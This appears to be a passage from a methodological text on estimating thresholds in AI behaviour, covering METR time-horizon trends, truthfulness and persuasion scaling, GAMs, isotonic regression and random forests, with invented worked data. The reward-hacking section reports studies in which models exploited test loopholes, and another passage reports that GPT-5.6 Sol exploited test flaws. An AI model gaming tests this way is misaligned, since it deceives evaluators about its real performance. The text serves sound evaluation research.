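The post did not test a bent line, though its author thought that one with a break around o1 would fit METR's original graphs better than a straight line. The main analysis used only the newer data, which don't go back far enough. After a METR researcher pointed out that data back to 2019 existed, the author refitted the four shapes to the combined series. They still fit about equally well, although the combined series had a kink that a single smooth trend did not fit well.

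### Has METR's trend levelled off?

Measurements from 2026 contradict the single sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so a model released after June 2025 should already be above half, and no later model should have more than about twice its horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, a horizon of 4.9 hours (95% interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). A year later, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported on METR's latest update, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour working week is about eight times 4.9 hours and almost four times the upper end of the interval.

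Faisal's figures are second-hand, and METR had added longer tasks to its test in the meantime, so the factor of eight is rough. Still, in METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) agree with Faisal on the direction and describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. In June, for example, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. A bend near the end of the series could therefore come from a scoring decision.

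The two-component model is harder to rule out because its forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls behind. After the June 2026 inflection, the reasoning component can at most double the horizon, with perhaps a little more from the base component. Faisal reports that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had calculated the same tenfold rate, up from threefold before 2024, and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If horizons keep growing at that rate, those of early 2027 models should be well above what the two-component model allows.

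Other data from 2026 also show growth, though not always at METR's pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's test consists of software tasks that a computer can mark, so it may overstate progress on messier work. OpenAI's agents still improved, however. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

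There may be a second acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. A steeper slope fits better once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An outside evaluator with only the public models would have had little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

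### Is there a critical model size for truthfulness?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looks for a threshold in model size. The study covers 63 base models, meaning models that developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, from 16 families. It compares their scores on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. For each pair of neighbouring sizes within a family, Amin calculates

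coupling = change in TruthfulQA / change in HellaSwag

A negative coupling means that the larger model is better at what Amin calls reasoning but less truthful. The critical size is the model size at which the coupling crosses zero. For Pythia, a family of eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, Amin estimates a critical size of 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

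Amin models the coupling as γ₀·log₁₀(*N*/*N*c), where *N* is the number of parameters, *N*c is the critical size and γ₀ sets the slope. Plotted against the logarithm of size, the coupling is a straight line that crosses zero at *N*c without bending, so *N*c is not a breakpoint in the segmented-regression sense. Amin describes the change as a sharp transition, but under this formula TruthfulQA falls ever more slowly as HellaSwag improves, levels off and then gradually starts to rise.

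The interval's lower end is 17% below the estimate, while its upper end is almost four times the estimate and larger than the largest Pythia model. Even on a logarithmic scale, the upper side is about seven times as long as the lower. This is probably because Pythia has only two models above 3.5 billion parameters, at 6.9 and 12 billion. Amin resampled the data 1,000 times within families and refitted the zero crossing each time. If each resample draws eight Pythia models with replacement, the chance that it contains neither of those two is (6/8)⁸, or 10%. The crossing then has to be extrapolated, and some resamples may not have one. If the analysis discarded those resamples, the true uncertainty is even larger.

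Pythia's coupling may not turn positive at all. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight models, including the two above the supposed critical size. A correlation this negative is compatible with TruthfulQA scores levelling off in the largest models, but it makes a clear rise unlikely.

The abstract gives 3.5 billion without saying that the interval applies to Pythia alone. The other families have quite different critical sizes:

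| Family | Models | Critical size (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 4 | none found |
| Qwen3 | 5 | none found |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 60, and Falcon's depends on only two couplings, one for each gap between its three models. Amin accepts that there is no universal threshold and attributes the differences to architecture and training data. This explanation is reasonable, but noise could also account for some of the differences.

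Amin's independent confirmation is weaker than it sounds. In the OLMo family, the models with one and seven billion parameters both score 31.1% on TruthfulQA, while HellaSwag rises by 13.9 points, so the measured coupling is zero. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, which gives a score of 31% a standard error of about 1.6 points. The true change could plausibly be two points in either direction, which would make the coupling 0.14 or −0.14, and Amin counts anything beyond ±0.1 as clearly positive or negative. Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the boundary, then found that OLMo lies on it.

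Truthfulness may well fall at first and then rise as models grow, since earlier researchers had found the same pattern. The estimate that the turn happens at 3.5 billion parameters is hardly usable outside the Pythia family, and even within it the data are consistent with a turn at a size larger than the largest model.

### Does reward hacking start at a certain size?

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of automatic tests with three known loopholes. One loophole lets a model pass by submitting an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests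 and less than 10% on the complete ones.

At the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues conclude that hacking has a scale threshold in this environment. Their setup also lists a 32-billion-parameter model, but the comparison of sizes has no result for it, so the claim is based on three points. They did not fit a breakpoint or report an interval for one. A broken line with a flat left segment has three parameters, so it could have passed through all three points exactly, leaving no way to estimate the error.

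A smooth curve describes the same results quite well. In log-odds, the three rates are −2.44, −0.08 and 0.62. A straight line through the smallest and largest models, with log-odds plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts 42% for the middle model, compared with the observed 48%. The increase from 8% to 48% looks abrupt largely because the middle model is almost five times as large as the smallest.

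The model size at which the hack rate crosses a fixed level can't be estimated precisely here either. Beigi and colleagues treat a 25% hack rate as the start of sustained hacking during training. A line between the first two points reaches 25% anywhere from 2.9 to 4.6 billion parameters, depending on whether one uses the logarithm of size and the log-odds of the rate. Testing one model with 3 billion parameters would have narrowed the range considerably.

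The three models may not be strictly comparable, because the size comparison may mix base and instruction-tuned models. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 0.62 for recognising and explaining exploits, the same as the Qwen base model in another of the paper's comparisons, while the instruction-tuned version scores 0.74. The results at 14 billion parameters match those of the instruction-tuned model in the main experiment. If the comparison does mix the two types, part of the difference between the 7- and 14-billion models is not due to size.

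The same paper locates a threshold in training time with much better data, because it tests one model at many checkpoints. The 14-billion-parameter model's hack rate first stayed at 25% or more for two consecutive evaluations at about step 164. Requiring two consecutive evaluations makes a false alarm from one noisy measurement less likely, and an evaluator could apply the same rule to neighbouring models on a capability axis.

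Other experiments don't suggest a general size threshold for reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak automatic grader. The share of newly credited answers that a panel of reference graders rejected grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes. This is compatible with a threshold below 7 billion parameters but gives no sign of one above. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on questions about images. Hacking became less common with size, though the rate was still 11.9% for the largest model under the better of two rewards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that susceptibility depends on a model's capacity, architecture and pretraining data together. Most of its models began hacking after fine-tuning on data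 in which only 5% of the examples contained hacks.

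## What do generalized additive models add?

A broken line misplaces the start of a behaviour that begins gradually, and the fits described so far used only one predictor. A generalized additive model (GAM) uses smooth curves instead of straight pieces and can include several predictors at once. For the evaluator's problem, the model could be

log-odds of the behaviour = α + f₁(capability) + f₂(release date) + developer term

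Here α is the intercept, f₁ and f₂ are smooth curves, and the developer term is one number per company that raises or lowers the log-odds for all its AI models. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced this class of models in *Generalized Additive Models*. They replaced the straight-line terms in logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, with curves. Some terms can stay straight, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate when data are scarce.

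"Additive" means that the terms don't interact, so the capability curve has the same shape for every developer and date, but the threshold still differs between developers. The straight line in log-odds from the earlier fit to the invented data rises by 0.134 per index point and reaches a rate of 10% at 143.5. If one developer's models have twice the odds of misbehaving at any given capability, their log-odds are higher by ln 2, or 0.69, and they reach 10% about 5.2 index points earlier, at 138.3. Any report of a level crossing from a GAM should therefore state the developer and date it applies to.

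Eight AI models are too few for the full equation. With three developers, it has five parameters even if both curves are straight lines. Capability may also track release date so closely that we can't separate their effects. The examples below therefore use capability alone.

### Splines and the wiggliness penalty

GAM software usually builds each curve as a spline, which consists of polynomial pieces, typically cubic, that meet at points called knots. At each knot the value, slope and curvature of neighbouring pieces match, so the curve has no visible corner. The software writes the spline as a weighted sum of fixed curves, called basis functions:

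f(x) = β₁b₁(x) + β₂b₂(x) + … + β_K b_K(x)

In a common version, each basis function is a hump over part of the capability axis. Fitting the spline means choosing the height of each hump, so this is again a regression, with the heights as its coefficients.

With enough humps, the curve could pass through every observed rate and reproduce all the noise. The fit therefore includes a penalty. The statistician Simon Wood gives the usual form, which for a single curve means maximizing

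log-likelihood − ½λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The second derivative, f″, measures how fast the slope changes. It is zero for a straight line and large where the curve bends sharply. The integral adds up the squared bending along the axis, and λ controls how heavily that total is penalized. The curve follows every observation as λ approaches zero and approaches a straight line in log-odds as λ grows.

The knots matter much less than the breakpoint does in segmented regression, because software can place plenty of them and the penalty removes the unnecessary bends. A knot's position therefore doesn't indicate where a behaviour begins.

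### What smoothing does to a sharp start

A three-point average, a simple stand-in for a spline, shows the effect of smoothing without any software. Each smoothed rate is half the model's own rate plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The two end models have only one neighbour each, so their smoothed rates are two thirds of their own rate plus one third of their neighbour's.

| Capability index (invented) | Observed rate | Smoothed rate |
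|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 125 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 130 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 135 | 4% | 3.0% |
| 140 | 2% | 5.5% |
| 145 | 14% | 13.0% |
| 150 | 22% | 23.0% |
| 155 | 34% | 30.0% |

At 140 the rate rises from 2% to 5.5%, because it now includes a quarter of the next model's 14%. With straight lines between the points, the 5% crossing moves from about 141.3 to 139.0, and the 10% crossing only from 143.3 to 143.0.

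Smoothing shifts the rate of any interior model by a quarter of the second difference, which is the sum of the two neighbouring rates minus twice the model's own. At 140, the shift is (4 + 14 − 2 × 2)/4 = 3.5 percentage points. Smoothing raises the curve wherever it bends upward, so a sharp start looks earlier and more gradual than it is. It lowers the curve wherever it bends downward, as it does before a plateau, so the curve crosses the threshold later.

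Hastie and Tibshirani warn that a running mean, the simplest local average, is badly biased at the end points. In the invented data, it lowers the strongest model's rate from 34% to 30%, which moves the 30% crossing from 153.3 to 155. They suggest instead fitting a short straight line around each point, which follows a steady rise up to the last point. A penalized spline also reproduces straight lines, so it largely avoids this bias.

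The three-point average introduces bias but makes the estimates less noisy. If all the rates were equally noisy, it would cut the standard error of an interior point by about 40%. The reduction at 140 is smaller because the rate at 145 is noisier than the rate at 140.

### How the data choose the penalty

Effective degrees of freedom measure how flexible a smoothed curve is. They are the sum of how far each fitted value would move if its own observation rose by one unit. With the three-point average, the fitted value moves by ½ at each of the six interior models and by ⅔ at each end, for a total of 4.3. A straight line has 2 effective degrees of freedom, and a curve through all eight points has 8.

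Cross-validation chooses the penalty by leaving out each observation in turn and checking how well the rest predict it. A common shortcut, generalized cross-validation (GCV), needs only one fit:

GCV = (RSS/*n*) / (1 − EDF/*n*)²

RSS and *n* mean the same as in the BIC formula, and EDF is the effective degrees of freedom. A lower GCV score is better. For the invented rates, the straight line scores (257.9/8)/(1 − 2/8)² = 57. The three-point average has an RSS of 32.7 and scores 19, so the more flexible curve is better by GCV despite its extra degrees of freedom.

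Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) treats the bends in the curve as random draws, with a variance that shrinks as λ grows. It then picks the λ that makes the observed data most probable, averaged over all the curves the penalty allows. *Fast stable restricted maximum likelihood and marginal likelihood estimation*, by Wood, cites work by Reiss and Ogden that gives theoretical reasons to sometimes prefer REML to GCV. In small samples, GCV is more likely than REML to pick a curve that is much too wiggly.

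When the curve is fitted to the invented counts in log-odds, REML gives the heaviest possible penalty, which makes the curve a straight line. The data contain too little evidence of a bend on that scale. Adding a quadratic term lowers the deviance by only about 0.5, less than the average drop of 1 from a useless extra parameter. The earlier breakpoint test in log-odds also found no convincing bend.

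If an evaluator takes the start to be the point where a GAM's fitted rate reaches 5%, the estimate from eight models depends largely on the choice of penalty. The fitted rate reaches 5% at 137.9 with the heaviest penalty, and at about 142 with a penalty so light that the curve follows the observed rates at 140 and 145. The 10% crossing moves less, from 143.5 to about 144.

Standard intervals usually ignore the uncertainty in choosing λ, because they treat its value as fixed in advance. *On the degrees of freedom of the smoothing parameter* (Saefken, Kneib and Wood, 2025) points out that estimating λ from the data affects the degrees of freedom. An evaluator can roughly gauge the extra uncertainty by refitting the curve with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller, then reporting how far the crossing moves.

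### Three ways to define a threshold on a smooth curve

A GAM has no parameter like ψ, so the evaluator has to define the threshold separately. It can be a level crossing, where the fitted curve reaches a chosen value; the first point where the confidence interval for the slope lies entirely above zero, which is intended to mark the onset; or the point of greatest curvature, where the slope increases fastest. The table applies these rules to the straight line in log-odds that REML selects and to the three-point average.

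| Rule (invented data) | REML fit | Three-point average |
|---|---|---|
| Rate reaches 5% | 137.9 | 139.0 |
| Rate reaches 10% | 143.5 | 143.0 |
| Slope interval first excludes zero | 120 | between 140 and 145 |
| Greatest curvature of the rate | 150 | 140 |

The slope rule fails on the REML fit, which is a straight line. Its slope is clearly positive everywhere, so the rule places the onset at the weakest model tested. If the evaluator had also tested a weaker model, at 110, the rule might have placed the onset there instead.

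When applied to the three-point average, the rule gives a more sensible answer, but the answer depends on the number of runs. Between 135 and 140, the smoothed rate rises by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 5.6. Between 140 and 145, it rises by 7.5 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 11.6. With 200 runs per model and the same rates, the intervals would be half as wide, and the rule would find a rise between 135 and 140. With a fifth of the original runs, it would find no rise anywhere. The slope rule therefore tends to give a later onset when the evaluator uses fewer runs.

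Placing the threshold at the point of greatest curvature doesn't depend on statistical significance, but it is just as unreliable. For any rising straight line in log-odds, the rate curve always bends most sharply where the rate is 21%. In the invented data, that point is at 150, long after the behaviour has become common. On the log-odds scale, the same line has no curvature, so the rule gives no answer. Curvature is also harder to estimate than height or slope, because it depends on small differences between neighbouring slopes.

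The level crossing has the same meaning for every curve, and it doesn't change when the evaluator switches between rates and log-odds. The 10% crossing is also the most stable of the estimates, as it was with the broken lines.

The rules need different kinds of interval. A 95% pointwise interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one position fixed in advance. A 95% simultaneous interval has a 95% chance of containing the true curve at every position at once, so it is wider. At 140 on the REML fit, the pointwise interval for the rate is 4.0% to 10.3%, and the simultaneous interval is 3.5% to 11.6%. The simultaneous interval extends 2.45 standard errors from the fitted log-odds, compared with 1.96 for the pointwise interval.

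For a more flexible curve, the usual method is simulation. Wood's lecture slides, *Generalized Additive Models*, give a normal distribution for the spline coefficients around their estimates. A computer draws thousands of sets of coefficients from this distribution and records the largest distance, in standard errors, between each resulting curve and the fitted curve. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces 1.96 as the multiplier on the standard error.

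The slope rule searches the whole axis for the first significant rise, so it needs simultaneous intervals. With pointwise intervals, seven independent slope checks would produce at least one false rise about 16% of the time if the behaviour were completely flat. The chance is somewhat lower on a smooth curve because neighbouring slope estimates are correlated.

A pointwise interval is enough for a level crossing if the evaluator chose the level in advance. The interval for the threshold contains all positions where the pointwise interval for the rate includes 10%. For the REML fit, this gives about 140 to 146, assuming that the line is straight in log-odds. With a flexible spline, 95% is closer to the average coverage along the axis, and coverage can be lower near a sharp bend.

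### Curves that can only rise

A flexible curve can dip between models even when the evaluator believes that the behaviour only becomes more common with capability. Isotonic regression prevents such dips by finding the non-decreasing sequence of rates closest to the data. It makes no other assumption about shape.

When every model has the same number of runs, an isotonic fit takes any rate that is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average, and repeats this until no decrease remains. In the invented data, the 2% and 0% for the two weakest models both become 1%, and the 4% and 2% at 135 and 140 both become 3%. The fitted rates are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 14, 22 and 34%. The small rises at 130 and 135 are probably noise, so the first increase in an isotonic fit is a poor estimate of the onset.

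Isotonic regression also doesn't determine the curve between models. Any rising path from 3% at 140 to 14% at 145 fits equally well, so the 10% crossing could be anywhere in that gap. Linear interpolation puts it at 143.2, but that assumes the curve is straight between the two points.

In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) applied isotonic regression to METR's data for 18 AI models, fitting curves in which the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. These curves predicted held-out results somewhat better than METR's logistic curves, with a mean squared error of 0.1115 against 0.1212. However, an exponential trend explained 85% of the variation in the resulting time horizons, compared with 92% for the logistic ones.

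A likely reason is that an isotonic fit consists of flat steps. If a step lies close to the 50% level, a few changed results can move the crossing from one end of the step to the other. Gulyas reduces the problem by refitting the curve to many resamples and taking the point where the median curve crosses 50%. The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for isotonic regression, so each resample contains only *n*^(2/3) of the *n* observations. With eight AI models, each resample would contain only four, which would be of little use for locating a threshold. Gulyas's analysis has not been peer reviewed.

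A monotone spline is a compromise that lets the curve bend but never decrease. If the coefficients of a B-spline basis never decrease from left to right, neither does the curve, and the penalty still keeps it smooth. Some researchers go further and fit a monotone sigmoid to an upper quantile of the scores, which requires more data near the top of the range.

The assumption that risk only rises with capability is often wrong. A developer may train an unwanted behaviour out of its newer models. Some behaviours, such as accidentally deleting the wrong file, come from incompetence and should become rarer as models improve. In one of the reward-hacking experiments described earlier, larger models hacked less often.

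Suppose five models, in increasing order of capability, have rates of 2, 10, 20, 8 and 4%, each from the same number of runs. Isotonic regression averages the last three rates and returns 2, 10, 10.7, 10.7 and 10.7%. An evaluator looking for the point where the rate crosses 15% would find none, although the third model's rate was 20%. Also fitting an unrestricted curve takes little effort and would reveal the peak.

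### Does persuasion have a compute threshold?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compares a GAM with a straight line, using data from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

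Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect of 17 models without special training for persuasion, then related it to the logarithm of training compute, which spanned more than four orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 percentage points to the effect, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

They also fitted a GAM to allow for a curved relationship, and compared how well the two fits predicted estimates left out of the fitting. The supplement by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the lead in total log predictive density, where higher means better predictions:

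| Models | Better fit | Lead | Standard error of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Straight line | 0.51 | 2.54 |
| Given the same chat training by the researchers | GAM | 2.48 | 1.33 |
| Trained for chat by their developers | Straight line | 1.21 | 0.46 |

Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line in all three cases because the GAM was never significantly better. A straight line is a reasonable summary of a trend, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the trend is straight. The cleanest comparison is between the models with identical chat training, because that training doesn't vary with scale. For these models, the GAM outperforms the line by almost two standard errors, with only 12 estimates.

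The individual estimates for those models also suggest a curve. The effect rises from 1.7 points for Qwen1.5-1.8B to 5.4 for Qwen1.5-7B, which used about six times as much compute. It rises only from 8.0 to 8.7 between Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.1-405B, also a roughly sixfold increase in compute. The effect seems to grow fastest among small models, although picking such pairs after seeing the data can exaggerate the curve.

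The choice of curve also affects the estimate of where these models cross a given level. The straight line reaches a five-point effect at about 3 × 10²³ operations. Joining neighbouring estimates puts the first crossing at about 1.4 × 10²³, less than half as many. The effect for the next larger model, Qwen1.5-14B, is slightly below five points, so the unsmoothed data cross that level more than once.

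Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a product, may matter more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o with about the same estimated compute differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain from scale would require about 160 times as much compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, which used an estimated 50 times as much compute. A persuasion threshold based on compute alone would miss such a model.

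An earlier experiment found something closer to a threshold, but in a score for basic message quality rather than in model size. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) assigned 25,982 adults in the United States to a control group that saw no message or to read a short one by human researchers or one of 24 language models. Persuasion rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, and quadratic and cubic terms added nothing significant. The researchers also scored each model from 0 to 3 on whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The estimated persuasive effect was zero for models scoring 2 or less and rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After adjusting for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a basic skill can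 have a threshold that is hard to see when models are ordered by size.

The 2025 experiments also measured inaccurate claims, a harm that doesn't rise steadily with scale. Among models with identical chat training, the larger ones made fewer inaccurate claims. But among the developers' own versions, GPT-4.5's rate of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older and smaller GPT-3.5. A curve that could only rise or only fall with scale would miss one of these results.

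## Can random forests locate a threshold?

In a GAM without interaction terms, capability has the same effect on the log-odds for every kind of AI model. A random forest allows the effect to differ. It averages many decision trees, each of which sorts the AI models into groups whose members have similar event rates. But a forest needs data on many more AI models than evaluators usually have, and the cuts between its groups don't mark where a behaviour begins.

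### How a tree picks a split

A regression tree starts with all the observations in one group and cuts it in two. The algorithm tries every possible cut on every predictor, predicts the average rate on each side, and keeps the cut that most reduces the sum of squared errors. *Analyzing CART* (Klusowski, 2019) describes this rule as producing two groups that are each nearly uniform. The algorithm then cuts each group in the same way until it meets a stopping rule. The final groups are the leaves of the tree.

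The eight invented models allow seven cuts, each halfway between two neighbours. The five best are:

| Cut (invented data) | Average rate below | Average rate above | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132.5 | 1.3% | 15.2% | 703.5 |
| 137.5 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 552.0 |
| 142.5 | 2.0% | 23.3% | 210.7 |
| 147.5 | 4.0% | 28.0% | 200.0 |
| 152.5 | 6.6% | 34.0% | 405.7 |

The tree cuts at 147.5, well above the breakpoint of 140 from segmented regression. This puts the model at 145 in the low group, although its rate is seven times that of the model at 140. But a cut at 142.5 is nearly as good, and it becomes the best cut if the evaluator requires at least three models on each side.

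Where the tree cuts also depends on the measure of error. Many programs can choose cuts by binomial likelihood instead of squared error, usually through an option labelled "entropy". The invented counts are about 40 times as probable under the best fit with a cut at 142.5 as under the best fit with a cut at 147.5, so a tree that uses binomial likelihood cuts at 142.5. Binomial likelihood gives more weight to differences between low rates, which are less noisy.

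### Why the split comes late

A split separates high rates from low ones, so it tends to fall partway up the rise. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, give the exact condition for a smooth curve *f* and a best split *d*:

*f*(*d*) = (average below *d* + average above *d*)/2

In a simulated example, an S-shaped curve rises steeply between 0.2 and 0.8 on an axis from 0 to 1. The best split is at 0.5, where the curve is at 50%. The curve averages 9% to the left of the split and 91% to the right.

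Testing more AI models doesn't remove the delay. Suppose the true rate is 2% up to an index of 140 and then rises by 2.1 percentage points per index point. With unlimited models spread evenly from 120 to 155, the best split is at 145.4, where the true rate is 13%. If the evaluator adds stronger models up to 165 and the rate keeps climbing, the split moves to 149.3, where the true rate is 22%. The onset is at 140 in both cases, so the split depends on which models the evaluator tested as well as on the behaviour.

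Later cuts can get closer to the onset. In the invented data, the first cut is at 147.5 and the second is at 142.5, which leaves three groups with average rates of 2%, 14% and 28%. But the lowest cut in a tree isn't a reliable estimate of the onset either. If the algorithm then divided the five weakest models, it would cut at 127.5 or 132.5, where the differences are probably noise.

### From one tree to a forest

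A small change in the data can move a tree's first cut by several index points. Bagging reduces this instability by drawing many bootstrap resamples, growing a tree on each and averaging their predictions. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, added a second source of variety, which is to consider only a few randomly chosen predictors at each cut. He showed that, if the trees' predictions are right on average,

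forest error ≤ ρ × average error of a single tree

where error means mean squared error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different trees. Random choice of predictors helps by making the trees less alike. If capability is the only predictor there is nothing to choose, and the forest is just bagging.

Each resample leaves out about a third of the observations. The out-of-bag error measures how well the forest predicts each observation using only the trees that didn't train on it, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate test set. This error can be misleading if the evaluator enters the 400 individual runs instead of the eight rates. The trees that didn't train on a given run will almost always have trained on other runs of the same model, so the error measures how well the forest predicts another run of a model already in its training data. An evaluator who wants to predict results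 for new models should leave out all of a model's runs together.

Gradient boosting also combines trees but grows them in sequence, fitting each tree to the residuals of the trees before it. On the invented data, a first tree with one cut at 147.5 predicts 4% below the cut and 28% above it. The largest residual is at 145, where the observed rate is 10 points above the prediction, and the second tree cuts at 142.5. In practice, software adds only a small fraction of each tree's prediction and uses hundreds of trees.

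Boosting may be riskier than a random forest when some of the data are wrong. Breiman changed 5% of the labels in nine datasets and compared forests with AdaBoost, an older boosting method that gives extra weight to examples that earlier trees misclassified. On breast cancer data, AdaBoost's error rate rose by 43% and the forest's by 2%. An evaluator whose automatic grader mislabels some runs has reason to prefer a forest, although other boosting methods may be less sensitive than AdaBoost.

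### Reading a threshold from a forest

A forest has no single split to report. One option is to record the first cut in every tree. On the eight invented rates, the first cuts are spread roughly as follows:

| First cut (invented data) | Share of trees |
|---|---|
| 140 or below | 15% |
| 142.5 | 26% |
| 145 | 18% |
| 147.5 | 24% |
| 150 | 17% |

The median cut is at 145, but not much more than a quarter of the trees cut at any one position. A tree cuts at 150 whenever its resample omits the model at 150 and includes that model's two neighbours.

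This spread of split points is not a reliable confidence interval. Banerjee and McKeague explain that the ordinary bootstrap fails for split points, but subsampling, which draws smaller samples without replacement, works. They also show that the error of an estimated split shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary regression coefficient. In their simulations with 75 observations, the simplest 95% interval contained the true split only 88% of the time. A better one reached 96%, but it covered about a third of the axis.

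Banerjee and McKeague's real example comes from the Everglades, a Florida wetland where ecologists wanted to know how much phosphorus pollution harms a water plant. With 340 observations, the estimated split was at 12.8 parts per billion. They calculated four 95% intervals, of which the narrowest ran from 8.5 to 17.1 and the widest from 9.7 to 37.1. They suggest treating the lower end of an interval as a level that protects the ecosystem. That reading needs care, because the interval is for the split, and harm can begin well below the split.

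In *Classification Trees with Valid Inference via the Exponential Mechanism*, Bakshi and Panigrahi (2025) describe inference for fitted trees as largely unaddressed. They propose choosing each split at random, with probabilities that depend on the data, so that valid inference is possible afterwards.

The other option is to look for the steepest step in the partial dependence curve. Partial dependence is the average prediction as one predictor varies and the others keep their observed values. With capability as the only predictor, it is simply the forest's prediction. If every tree grows until each distinct model has its own leaf, one can calculate the curve exactly:

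| Capability index | Forest prediction (invented data) |
|---|---|
| 137.5 to 140 | 3.5% |
| 140 to 142.5 | 5.5% |
| 142.5 to 145 | 11.6% |
| 145 to 147.5 | 15.4% |
| 147.5 to 150 | 20.5% |
| 150 to 152.5 | 23.8% |
| above 152.5 | 28.8% |

The steepest step, at 142.5, is 6.1 percentage points high, only slightly more than the steps of 5.1 at 147.5 and 5.0 at 152.5, so a few different results could move it. The 10% crossing is also at 142.5, within about 1.5 index points of the crossings from every broken line and smooth curve fitted earlier except the straight line in the rate. As with those methods, a forest's level crossing is more dependable than its steepest step.

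### When predictors rise together

Partial dependence is harder to trust when two predictors are closely related. Suppose the five weakest invented models came out before 2025 and the other three later. If a tree's first cut can use only release date, it will separate these two groups. If the next cut uses capability, it falls at 152.5, among the newer models. The tree then predicts 2% for any older model, 18% for a newer model with capability up to 152.5, and 34% for a newer model above that.

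To calculate partial dependence at an index of 155, the software sets the index of all eight models to 155 and keeps their release dates. Five of them were released before 2025, when no model had an index of 155, and the tree predicts 2% for each. The average prediction across all eight is 14%. At an index of 150 the average is 8%, so the curve rises by only 6 points between 150 and 155, although the tree's prediction for newer models rises by 16 points.

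Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposes accumulated local effects to avoid such impossible combinations. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the capability axis into intervals.
2. For each model in an interval, calculate how much the prediction changes when its capability moves from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, with everything else about the model unchanged.
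3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

In the example, only the newest model lies in the interval from 150 to 155. Its prediction changes by 34 − 18 = 16 points, so the curve shows the full step.

Apley compared accumulated local effects with partial dependence on 200 simulated observations with two closely related predictors. The true outcome was the first predictor plus the square of the second, and he fitted a tree with 100 leaves. The accumulated local effects were close to the true straight line and curve. Partial dependence was badly wrong at low values because it used the tree's predictions for combinations of the two predictors on which the tree had no data.

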